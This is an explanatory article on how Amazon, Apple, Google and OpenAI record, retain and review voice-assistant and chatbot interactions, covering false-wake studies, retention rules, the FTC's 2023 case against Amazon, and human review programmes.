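# How technology companies monitor voice assistants and chatbots in use

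## How an assistant handles a request and where it can be checked

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini, which people use on speakers, phones and televisions and in cars. The companies that run these assistants keep records of what users ask and what the assistant says or does in return. They then use employees, contractors and other software to check some of these records, which is generally called monitoring. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, do much the same.

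No company could listen to every request its assistant receives. When Amazon first previewed an Alexa built on a large language model (software that composes text, the kind behind ChatGPT), it said Alexa handled tens of millions of interactions every hour. If ten million requests arrived each hour and each lasted ten seconds, about 28,000 people would have to listen without a break to keep up. Amazon had sold half a billion devices at the time of the preview, and more than 600 million are now in use. Companies therefore have to choose which requests to keep, which of those to review, and whether a person or a program reviews them. Following one request through the system shows where those choices arise.

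### From the wake word to the reply

Suppose someone says "Alexa, play Imagine Dragons", meaning the American rock band. The example comes from *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020), in which Amazon engineers described how the older Alexa worked.

A request starts with the wake word, the word or phrase that makes a device start recording. Software on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of that word. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device does not store or send audio until it finds a match or someone presses a button. After a match, a light or tone signals that recording has begun, and the audio streams to Amazon's servers, where more powerful software checks for the wake word again. If that check fails, the servers stop processing the audio and end the stream.

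According to this description, conversation in the kitchen before the wake word leaves nothing to inspect. A false wake, in which the device mistakes another sound for the wake word, leaves a recording that the customer can find in the account's history. A missed wake word is harder to detect because no audio reaches Amazon, so the company has no recording of the failed request.

The wake word has also become a less clear boundary between requests and other conversation. When a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices. This setting lets people continue without repeating the wake word, but Amazon acknowledges that the device may then pick up a remark meant for someone else in the room.

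Next, the servers use speech recognition to turn the audio into text. The customer can play the recording and read the transcript. Amazon's reviewers may do so too, though the company says that people review only "an extremely small sample" of interactions. Having both records makes errors easier to diagnose. In an example from Ponnusamy and colleagues, the software transcribed the band's name as "maj and dragons". Someone with only the transcript would see a request for an artist who does not exist, and could not easily tell whether the user or the software had got the name wrong.

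In the system that Ponnusamy and colleagues built, the text can change once more before the assistant acts on it. A program looks up the transcript in a database and, if it finds a version that performs better, silently substitutes it, which is called a rewrite. The engineers chose not to ask users to confirm each rewrite because asking would annoy them. A reviewer investigating an error therefore needs both the original transcript and its replacement.

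Interpretation turns the words into something a computer can carry out. The older Alexa mapped "play despicable me" to "Music|PlayMusicIntent|AlbumName: despicable me", which gives a subject area, an intended action, and the item it applies to. For a request to play Imagine Dragons, the item would be an artist's name. An assistant can misinterpret a request even when the transcript is perfect. The older Alexa could not interpret "don't play this song again skip", although it could handle "thumbs down this song". Amazon does not list the interpretation as something customers can see in their history, but its engineers can study it. Ponnusamy and colleagues used three months of anonymized records covering millions of customers.

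Then the assistant acts, in this case by calling a music service, and records of the request may reach other companies. Amazon keeps its own record of what Alexa did. If a skill (a third-party app that runs inside the assistant) handles the request, Amazon may send the skill's developer the content of the request, including the transcript but not the voice recording. If the customer doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the content to several skills before launching the one that seems best suited. Each developer can then hold information that Amazon's reviewers have no evident way to inspect.

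Finally, Alexa replies aloud, either announcing that the music is starting or apologizing that it could not find "maj and dragons". The customer can look up this reply afterwards. The record often shows only indirectly whether the right music played, for instance when the user next says "stop".

Together these traces make up the log, the stored record of a request. It contains the audio or text, the system's interpretation, the response and technical data. In the system that Ponnusamy and colleagues described, data from speech recognition, interpretation and speech output went to a separate database without delaying the reply.

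Logs differ between companies. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, before the newest Siri came out, describes a smaller default record, which contains a transcript, the category of request, whether Siri completed it, and some device data. Apple ties these to a random identifier that changes several times an hour, and may review a subset. It keeps no audio by default. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, from October 2026, lists the audio and Siri's response among the data Apple may store for users who opt in. For everyone else, an Apple reviewer who read the transcript "play maj and dragons" would have no recording to compare it with.

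### Replies that nobody wrote in advance

Older assistants typically answer a music request with a sentence that an employee wrote beforehand, with gaps for the song and the artist. Staff can read all of these sentences before customers hear them. This check doesn't cover everything the assistant says, because skills bring in content from outside developers.

A language model composes each reply piece by piece instead of working from such a list. It draws on the user's words, the conversation so far and whatever instructions and information the company supplies. In its technical account of Alexa+, Amazon acknowledged that these models often give different answers to the same question and sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements that read like true ones. Amazon considers this workable in some chat but not when the assistant controls devices in a home or reports the news.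 Its remedy is grounding, which ties an answer to information retrieved from a source, such as reporting from the Associated Press or Reuters. Grounding limits what the model is likely to say, but the model still produces new wording each time that no one at the company has read in advance.

Requests also take a less fixed route through the system. Alexa+ sends each request to whichever of several models suits it, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon (2025) described the next layer as "experts", each a group of systems, instructions and connections to outside services for a particular type of task. Alexa+ can combine several operations, so one request can book a restaurant table and text a friend about it. It can also use a website to arrange an oven repair, which Amazon advertises as needing no supervision by the customer. If such a chain failed, a log of only the request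 and the final reply would do little to explain why. A reviewer would also want to know which model handled the request, what instructions it had, and which operations Alexa+ performed in what order.

Personalization also makes the reviewer's job harder. Alexa+ draws on remembered tastes and past purchases, and customers can choose among four personality styles, including "Sassy". Two households can ask the same question and get different answers that are both suitable. Amazon says human reviewers may judge whether a response was "properly personalized", which is hard without knowing something about the customer. The voice now varies too. Alexa+ can sound excited when the customer's team wins, and Apple uses one of its new models to generate expressive speech on the device. A reviewer reading only a transcript would miss a badly chosen tone.

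Companies cannot approve every reply, so they approve the response rules (written instructions on what the assistant should say, refuse or avoid) and the model's performance on test questions. Apple had in-house graders compare answers from its new main server model with answers from the 2025 version. The graders preferred the new model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the old one on 8.7 percent. This is good evidence about ordinary answers but much weaker evidence about rare bad ones, which a test set may never provoke. Apple therefore also uses red teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful replies.

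All three big voice assistants are moving to language models, but none has finished. As of July 2026, Amazon offered Alexa+ to all customers in the United States and Canada, and in early access in eight other countries. Devices that cannot run it stay on the original Alexa.

Google (2025) launched Gemini for Home in October 2025, describing the earlier smart home as "transactional, not conversational". The voice assistant was still in early access in April 2026, according to Google's update log. Simons (2026) reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* that Google began removing the older Google Assistant from Android phones in September 2026. The older assistant will keep working on speakers and smart displays until August 2, 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

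Apple, the last to move, announced Siri AI in *WWDC26* (2026). This new version of Siri generates answers, acts across apps and keeps a history of conversations. It arrived with the iPhone software released on September 14, the date given in Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* described Siri AI as an English-language beta that users had to switch on, some of them after a wait. At launch Apple did not offer it in China, or on iPhones, iPads or watches in the European Union. Apple trained its own models for Siri AI and refined them using Gemini's outputs, according to an Apple executive quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

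Apple's design also limits who can check a generated reply. Some requests run entirely on the user's device. Harder ones go to a server system called Private Cloud Compute, and Apple says that it neither stores the data processed there nor has access to it. Apple may collect the approximate size of the request and response, the features involved and the time taken. Users can switch on a report of the requests their device sends and export it. The design strongly protects privacy but makes oversight harder, because Apple could not tell from a reply's size and timing whether it was wrong unless the user shared more.

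### Why companies check, and when

Most day-to-day monitoring checks whether the assistant did what the user wanted. In Amazon's example, a reviewer finds that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. People can review only a small fraction of requests this way. Amazon engineers wrote in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) that human labelling cannot keep pace with systems that need constant updating, so companies increasingly learn from users' reactions and reserve manual work for auditing and quality control.

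Companies check for danger and misuse separately from quality, because a harmful exchange can score well on a quality measure. Someone who asks how to hurt another person and gets clear, usable instructions may appear fully satisfied. To catch such exchanges, companies use safety classifiers, software that flags conversations likely to involve danger or a breach of the rules. Apple uses "guardrail" models for particular languages to keep its assistant within limits on sensitive content.

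The law adds duties that apply however well the assistant performs. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, Amazon asks for a parent's permission before anyone can use a skill that its developer has directed at children under 13, so it needs a way to establish that a parent agreed. Amazon also answers customers' requests for copies of their data and has to carry out deletions. These duties can conflict with the search for rare faults, because engineers would like to keep more records for longer, while privacy law often pushes companies to keep fewer.

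A live check happens while the request is in progress and can stop a mistake before it reaches the user. Examples are the second test for the wake word and the spoken code that Amazon lets customers require before Alexa places an order. Live checks have to be fast, and unless they ask the user for confirmation, they have to be automatic, because an employee would have no time to read a reply before the speaker delivers it. Checks can also add delay, and Amazon describes a tension between accuracy and speed in Alexa+ even without counting them.

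A check made after the assistant has responded uses the log. It can take hours, compare thousands of similar requests, and include a person listening to the recording. It is too late to change the response the user received, but the findings can be used to change later responses.

The rewrite system of Ponnusamy and colleagues worked both during requests and offline. During a request, it only looked up a stored replacement for the user's wording, which took very little time. Offline, a slower program searched new logs every day for better replacements. It withheld any rewrite that led to failed interactions significantly more often than the original wording did. Another model, trained to recognize failures from the user's words and Alexa's response, determined which interactions had failed, so the accuracy of the check depended on that model.

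The method works well for "play maj and dragons" because many people run into the same error, and one stored correction fixes it for all of them. A reply that a language model composes for one person may never occur again, so correcting that reply alone would help nobody. When the company checks the reply later, it has to identify the kind of mistake and find a change that prevents similar ones.

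## What is recorded, how long it is kept and who can open it

A company can check a reply afterwards only if it has kept a record of the request. A smart speaker starts that record when it detects the wake word, and if it does so by mistake, it can send the company speech that nobody meant to share. Users have sued Amazon and Google over such recordings, in the Garner and Kumandan cases. The company's retention rules and the customer's settings determine how long a recording is kept, and internal controls determine which employees can open it.

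### How a false wake gets through

For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took full control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. They found that the wake-word detector gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembled the wake word. If the score was above 0.57, the Echo switched on its light and started streaming audio. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the Echo sent no audio. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or carrying a call, which made it easier to interrupt but raised the risk of a false wake.

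Making the detector stricter reduces recordings of people who aren't talking to it, but causes it to miss more people who are. The detector also has to be small enough to run constantly on cheap hardware. The one for the wake word "Computer" took up less than two megabytes, but detection still used about half of the Echo's processing capacity.

Voice assistants can mistake other sounds for their wake word, so companies add a second check on their servers. Schönherr and colleagues found such a check at Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. It can shorten an accidental recording but can't prevent it, because the device starts uploading before the servers respond. When Amazon's servers disagreed with the Echo, the whole exchange took one to two seconds, and by then the Echo had uploaded at least that much sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the servers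 made the same mistake as the device, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

To guard against television advertisements that mention Alexa, Amazon also stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of known sounds, on the Echo and a larger set on its servers. When someone says the wake word on live television, the servers receive the same sound from many homes at once and signal the devices to stop. The Echo also sent its fingerprint matches to Amazon, and Schönherr and colleagues warned that the company could use them to work out what a household watches.

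The Echo sent microphone audio only while its indicator light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other brands the team tested, except for a Xiaomi speaker. It seemed to upload sounds close to its wake word while its light was off, apparently so that the server could override the device's decision.

When Alexa activates by mistake, the audio stays in the Amazon customer's history even if the mistake is recognized. In 2020 the history labelled such entries as audio not intended for Alexa. According to Google's current *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if Gemini responds to an accidental activation, Google treats the input like any other. Google also uses transcripts of accidental recordings to reduce future accidental recordings. Google's recordings may begin a few seconds before the activation, compared with a fraction of a second for Amazon's, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo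 Devices, and Your Privacy*.

Some engineers are now working on a further check that uses the words themselves. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes software that runs after speech recognition and suppresses the assistant's response if the speech was probably meant for someone else. It learns from what users do next and typically adds less than 60 milliseconds of delay. The test data came from a commercial voice assistant, and human annotators labelled 1,309 of the 3,667 interactions as unintentional. That is more than a third of the test set, but it is not an estimate of the rate in people's homes. A filter like this prevents an unwanted answer, but the system has already turned the speech into text by the time it runs.

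### How often speakers wake by mistake

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reported a worst case of 1.43 false wakes for every 10,000 words spoken near a device. The figure still circulates, and an August 2026 article in The BL:UF, *Your Voice Assistant Doesn't Just Mishear You Sometimes*, presented it as a general rate.

The researchers played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows, just over a million words, to seven smart speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet. They did this twice in Boston and twice in London. A camera captured the lights that signal an activation, and the team also examined network traffic and the recordings listed in Amazon and Google accounts. They used the subtitles to exclude cases in which a character had said the wake word.

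The 1.43 figure belongs to one combination, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the teen drama *Riverdale*. The same combination produced the study's highest hourly rate, 0.95. The *Riverdale* episodes contained about 70,000 words, so the figure rests on roughly ten false wakes. A third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" reached only 0.18 an hour on its own worst show. (The Dubois and colleagues project page credits the 0.95 to a Google speaker playing *The West Wing*, but the paper's breakdown by device gives the Echo Dot.)

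Rates across all 12 shows are more useful. The two devices that woke by mistake most often, that same Echo Dot and a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana, did so about 0.40 times an hour, and Apple's HomePod did so 0.38 times. For the Echo Dot, that is about 0.5 times per 10,000 words, roughly a third of the famous figure. At 0.40 times an hour, a speaker near a television for two and a half hours a day would make about one accidental recording daily.

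Most of these recordings were short. Half of the HomePod's false wakes lasted at least four seconds, and a tenth lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch a sentence or two of private conversation. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that any of the speakers recorded constantly.

The results varied a good deal with the material. Consumer Reports' *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't* described an earlier test with audiobooks, in which researchers counted 63 false wakes in 21 hours. Amazon told the magazine that false wakes happen "in rare cases". Dubois and colleagues later decided against audiobooks because written text differs from conversation and audiobooks usually have only one narrator.

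Schönherr and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. They put them in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker and attached a light sensor to each indicator light. The English material was 13 samples of television, news and speech recordings, each about 24 hours long, and the team played every sample twice. The wake word "Alexa" produced 99 false wakes, or about one every three hours of material. "Computer" produced 77, "Amazon" 57 and "Echo" 43. Google's speaker had 16, Apple's HomePod had 8, and a Cortana speaker had 197. Typical mistakes were hearing "a lesson" as "Alexa" and "a city" as "Hey Siri", and a car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa.

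The HomePod was among the worst devices in one study and the best English-language device in the other, probably partly because the teams counted different things. Schönherr and colleagues replayed each suspected false wake ten times to confirm it. Dubois and colleagues counted every distinct false wake, and most of theirs recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. The shows and software versions also differed. The broader count is more relevant to privacy, because a false wake that never happens again can still upload someone's conversation.

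Schönherr and colleagues also tested the second check and found that, depending on the wake word, the servers accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly activated the device. Microsoft's servers did much better, accepting only 8 of Cortana's 197 false wakes. But the speaker had already recorded something in all 197 cases.

Both studies used devices with software from 2019 or 2020, so current rates could be higher or lower. Television is also a demanding test because people on it talk almost without pause. But with hundreds of millions of devices in use, even a much lower rate would leave a company with a great many accidental recordings.

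Customers can check their account history to see what their speaker recorded, and Dubois and colleagues provide some evidence that this history is nearly complete. For Amazon and Google devices, between 96 and 99 percent of false wakes appeared both on camera and in the history. Four false wakes lit up a device but did not appear in the history, and for three of those the network traffic suggested that the device had sent audio.

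### What Amazon, Apple and Google keep

The table compares the companies' retention and deletion rules as of 2026. Amazon's column covers Alexa. Apple's comes from the general terms for Siri and the separate terms for users who opt in to sharing more. Google's covers Gemini on phones, in cars and on the web, but not on smart speakers, because its notice doesn't list them.

| | Amazon | Apple | Google |
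|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Saves it unless the customer chooses otherwise | Does not store it unless the user opts in, then keeps it for up to two years | Saves it with the user's activity |
| Text | Saves it with the audio | Keeps transcripts for up to two years | Keeps chats for 18 months |
| Automatic deletion | After 3 or 18 months, if the customer asks | At the end of Apple's own period | Can change to 3 months, 36 months or never |
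| Strictest setting short of turning the assistant off | Deletes audio after processing and text after 30 days | Default setting, with no stored audio | Deletes new chats after 72 hours |
| Kept for longer | Copies linked to feedback, records of actions, de-identified data | Reviewed interactions, beyond two years | Reviewed chats, for up to three years |

Amazon's strictest setting is to save no recordings, but the company still keeps the text of requests for 30 days after the customer's last request in a conversation. It therefore keeps the earlier parts of a long conversation for more than 30 days. Amazon uses this text to improve its services and to let customers review their requests. The setting also disables voice ID, which recognizes who in the household is speaking, because that feature depends on stored recordings.

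Some related data remains after a customer deletes a recording from their Alexa history. If the customer has told Alexa about a problem or clicked the thumbs-down icon, Amazon keeps a copy of the related transcripts. It may also keep records of what Alexa did and of products the customer searched for. Skill developers keep whatever they received. While Amazon is processing a deletion, Alexa may continue to use the data to personalize its answers, and models that Amazon has already trained on the data stay in use.

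Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer, so later deleting everything in the account doesn't delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. Turning off the Keep Activity setting prevents Google from using future chats to train its models, unless the user sends feedback. If the user does send feedback, Google may also collect the last 24 hours of chats and keep what it has reviewed for up to three years. Even with the setting off, human reviewers may read chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

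Apple gives the user less control over stored text. The deletion setting described in Apple's terms covers the transcripts on the user's device, while Apple's own copies are labelled with a random identifier that changes periodically. The identifier now changes more often than in 2019, when it stayed attached to a device's data for six months, as Apple (2019) explained after a controversy over contractors. Changing it more often makes it harder to assemble one person's requests into a profile. It presumably also makes it harder to find all of that person's transcripts to delete them, or to reconstruct a long conversation that went wrong.

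The companies also collect more than speech. Google's notice lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps, screen content and the names of smart home devices among the data that Gemini may collect, depending on the features and permissions in use. A reviewer may need some of this to judge whether an answer was right. For example, a reviewer can't check Gemini's summary of a screen from the request alone. But storing the screen content can expose people who never spoke to the assistant, such as the sender of a message.

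### Keeping speech on the device

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could keep their voice recordings off Amazon's servers with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". It worked on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, for customers in the United States whose devices were set to English. According to The BL:UF, Amazon told affected customers that it was ending the setting because its new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud, and said that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers had used it. That share is hard to interpret without knowing whether Amazon counted all Alexa customers or only owners of the three models.

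Few people lost anything when Amazon removed the old setting, but it offered a different type of protection from the one that remains. It kept the audio on the device, and an outside researcher could have tested this by watching the network traffic. A customer who now chooses not to save recordings still sends them to Amazon and relies on the company to delete them after processing, and no one outside Amazon can observe whether it does.

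Siri processes some speech on the user's device, and its settings show whether a particular device does this. Otherwise, the audio goes to Apple's servers. Some tasks don't require Apple's servers to access personal content. For example, when someone asks Siri to read out unread messages, Siri instructs the phone to do it, and Apple does not receive the messages.

Record-keeping matters more with Siri AI because it draws on more of what is on the phone. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the new version as more useful for finding details on the phone but said this requires deeper access. Tiny Core Studios (2026), a small software studio summarizing Apple's announcement, wrote that the new Siri's conversation history stays on the device and in iCloud storage with end-to-end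 encryption, so only the user's own devices can decrypt it. Before the release, MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) relayed a report that users would be able to keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever.

A company that keeps little data has less to learn from when its assistant makes mistakes. Apple seems to have run into this problem. From iOS 27, it asks users for permission to train on their data. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) attributes this change to the needs of Siri AI. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so their requests may not represent everyone's.

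### The US government's case against Amazon

On May 31, 2023, the US Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and children's privacy law. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) sets out the allegations, which were never tested at trial because the two sides had already agreed to settle.

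The government alleged that since the first Echo, Amazon's default had been to keep voice recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a customer had stopped using the account years earlier. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon added the option to delete recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months but did not change the default.

Children were central to the case. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids companies from keeping a child's data for longer than is reasonably necessary. Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer the child, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes required keeping recordings forever. It also said that children's speech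 differs from adults', which made the recordings valuable for training Alexa.

The second allegation was that, until mid-2019, Amazon removed only the audio when a customer deleted a recording. It kept the written transcript in other data stores, where it remained available for improving products. Customers had no way of noticing this, because both the "play" button and the text disappeared from the screen.

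Amazon also had trouble deleting location data from the Alexa app, and the government described a series of failed repairs. Amazon found the problem in February 2018 and marked it as fixed in October. In April 2019 it discovered that the fix had not worked, and acted that September. It then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. Meanwhile, employees regularly used data from the affected data stores to improve Alexa.

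The government alleged that between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' voice recordings. About 15,000 of them had no business need for it, and many did not work on Alexa products. Amazon's internal "least permission" policy at the time prohibited employees from having more access than their jobs required.

Under the settlement, Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million. According to the FTC, the proposed order also required Amazon to delete children's inactive Alexa accounts and to tell users about the case and about how it keeps and deletes data. It barred Amazon from misrepresenting those practices, and from using voice or location data to create or improve products after a customer had asked Amazon to delete that data. Amazon also had to set up a privacy programme, but only for location data. None of the terms the FTC announced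 limits how many employees may open voice recordings.

The BL:UF reported that Amazon paid without admitting or denying the allegations, which is common in such settlements. Amazon now tells customers that deleting a recording from their history also deletes the transcript, and it lists the exceptions. The FTC advised other businesses to check backups and separate databases when they delete a file. This is hard even for a company with Amazon's resources, as its engineers believed for months that they had solved the problem with the location data.

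### Why an access policy is not enough

Amazon's policy in 2018 implied that only people with a relevant job could open recordings, but the government alleged that about half of the 30,000 employees with access had no such job. A policy like this takes effect only when someone sets matching permissions in each database, and then removes them when an employee changes teams or a project ends.

The government alleged that 30,000 people could open recordings, but it did not allege that they had done so. To find out how many listened, Amazon would need access logs, which record who opened which file and when. A company can compare these logs with the work it assigned and look for employees who open recordings their tasks don't require or who search for a particular customer. Logs reveal misuse only if someone examines them, and they have to cover every copy of the data, including copies that are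 easy to overlook, such as the transcripts and locations in Amazon's secondary stores.

On the same day, the FTC also charged Ring, Amazon's home security camera business, with allowing any employee or contractor to view customers' private videos. Both cases ended in settlements, but they suggest that broad access was not limited to the Alexa team.

Customers cannot check for themselves who has accessed their recordings. As Amazon describes it, Alexa's history doesn't list the employees who have opened a recording. Amazon mentions "multiple safeguards" around human review, but its examples are customer settings, such as deleting recordings or managing how Amazon uses them, which give little information about permissions inside the company. Apple is more specific on one point. Its terms allow only Apple employees to hear Siri audio, though they don't specify how many.

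Removing identifiers limits the damage when someone opens a file. According to The BL:UF, contractors who reviewed Alexa clips in 2019 could see an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number. Google now separates chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them, and Apple uses its rotating identifier. Neither measure makes a recording anonymous, because people say names and addresses aloud and a voice can identify the speaker. Some context also has to accompany the request. Google keeps data such as device type and location information with reviewed chats, and an Apple reviewer may see contact names to judge whether Siri called the right person.

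An independent audit would give stronger evidence that access is limited. An auditor could choose employees at random and compare their permissions with their current jobs, then try to open recordings from an account that should have no access. The auditor could also delete test recordings and search every data store for what remains. The repeated failures with location data are a good reason to repeat the audit regularly, because a system that passes once can fail after the next change.

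Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for harder requests, is designed to make it technically impossible for staff to open the data, even if someone grants them permission. The system now extends to outside cloud providers, including Google. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quoted an Apple executive as saying that Apple's devices will communicate only with software that Apple has signed, or cryptographically marked as approved. This would stop a device from sending a request to a server running altered software. But Apple decides what to sign, so outsiders would have to inspect the approved software to confirm that it keeps no copy of the data.

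## How people review recordings and conversations

In human review, employees or contractors listen to or read real interactions and then label or rate them. Only some of the 30,000 Amazon employees who allegedly had access to Alexa recordings did this work. Most of what outsiders know about the daily work comes from reviewers who talked to journalists. The main account for Alexa is a Bloomberg investigation that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette printed in April 2019. Seven people who had worked on the programme spoke to the reporters despite having signed nondisclosure agreements. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents and real prompts to describe how hundreds of contractors read users' ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI.

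### Choosing what to review

Amazon told Fortune (2019) that its reviewers heard a very small number of interactions from "a random set of customers". Random selection is the right method for estimating how often an assistant fails. Suppose Alexa gets 5 percent of requests wrong and reviewers check 1,000 requests chosen at random. The standard error of their estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95 of every 100 such samples would give a figure within twice that distance of the truth, so the reviewers would usually report something between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many requests Alexa receives, so a tiny fraction of the total can be enough. (Picking customers and then taking several requests from each would be somewhat less precise, because requests from one household resemble each other.)

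The same sample of 1,000 requests is nearly useless for finding rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 100,000 requests, the sample has a 1 percent chance of including a case. Reviewers would need about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance. Yet Alexa handles, by a low estimate, ten million requests an hour, so the failure would happen about 100 times an hour. If reviewers find no dangerous answers to 1,000 random requests, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which at Alexa's scale could still mean 30,000 an hour.

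Companies therefore also look for particular kinds of request. One reviewer in Boston told Bloomberg about searching stored recordings for phrases such as "Taylor Swift" and marking that the customer meant the singer. Such searches produce plenty of examples, but only of difficulties that someone already knows about. Companies also use complaints to find failures. At Google, specially trained teams review the feedback that users send about Gemini, along with the conversations it refers to. Those conversations contain far more failures than a random sample would, but only failures that users noticed and bothered to report, which leaves out false answers that they believed.

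### Hiding who is speaking

Companies try to remove identifying details before a reviewer opens the file. Amazon said in 2019 that its reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify the person or account. Bloomberg found that reviewers could see first names and account numbers, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement.

Personal information is easier to remove from text than from audio. OpenAI runs conversations through Privacy Filter, a small language model that it has also released publicly. According to OpenAI, the released version labels the whole text in one pass and masks eight categories of information: private names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a corrected version of a standard test, it found about 98 percent of what it should have masked, and about 97 percent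 of what it masked did need masking. OpenAI uses a further-trained version internally, and that version's error rates may differ.

If the filter has an independent 2 percent chance of missing each identifying detail, a chat with ten such details has an 18 percent chance that at least one gets through. The filter could perform better or worse on real chats than it did on the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers and makes more mistakes when it has little context, especially in short texts. None of the filter's eight categories covers a person's illness, job or family, so a story can identify someone without containing anything the filter is designed to catch.

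Project Lily's reviewers also see a "user memories summary" above the prompt. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. This presumably helps reviewers judge personalized replies, but it restores some of the context that makes people recognizable.

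Masking can also remove information a reviewer needs. In OpenAI's example, the filter hides the date of a product launch in a work email. If a user asked ChatGPT to summarize that email, the reviewer could not check whether the summary gave the right date.

### Turning a request into a label

Alexa reviewers in 2019 listened to recordings and typed what customers had said. Some then compared the whole command with the software's transcription and Alexa's response, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon employees listen to what people say to Alexa*, a reprint of a Guardian report. Others linked artists' names to entries in Amazon's database. If Alexa had transcribed a request as "maj and dragons", a reviewer would type "Imagine Dragons" and attach the band's entry. The recording and the corrected text could then serve as a training example for the speech recognition software.

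Two workers in Bucharest told Bloomberg that each reviewer handled as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. At that rate, a reviewer who took no breaks would have about 32 seconds to listen to, type up and label each clip. That is enough for a clear question about the weather, but tight for a muffled conversation that the reviewer has to replay several times. Reviewers shared files in internal chat rooms when they needed help with a word.

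Reviewing a chatbot rarely involves transcription, but judging its replies is harder because a question can have many acceptable answers. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the project's contractors first write a summary of what the user was trying to do, then critique several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rate each from one to seven. Writing the summary first probably helps, because a reviewer who has misunderstood the request will misjudge every version.

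Many of the criteria concern style. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter users less, use fewer emojis, sound more restrained and stop presenting itself as a person. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say "I found some information", but it may not claim to be a chef or to know how something feels. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a polite, well-organized reply with a subtle error could score highly. Tom's Hardware inferred that at least one other team checks facts, and reported that OpenAI handles manual safety checks separately.

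Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's replies were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says reviewers compare several replies to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It then uses their judgements in reinforcement learning, a type of training that makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

A common way to do this is to train a second model to score each reply and predict which ones reviewers will prefer. If two replies score a and b, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal and about 73 percent if the first reply scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the reviewers' actual choices. The company can then use the second model to score huge numbers of new replies that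 no person has read, and adjust the chatbot to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones.

In this way, a few thousand ratings can correct a type of mistake across millions of conversations, including ones with new wording. The process also spreads the reviewers' errors. If reviewers tend to give long answers an extra point, the second model will learn to do the same, and the chatbot will become long-winded with everyone.

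### The disclosures of 2019

Voice assistants had been on sale for years before most users learned that people listened to the recordings. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people working on Alexa recordings, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Most of what they heard was dull, but some of it was private, such as a woman singing in the shower, or alarming, such as a child screaming for help.

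Two reviewers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it was not Amazon's job to interfere. Reviewers were supposed to flag bank details and full names as "critical data", according to The Irish Times.

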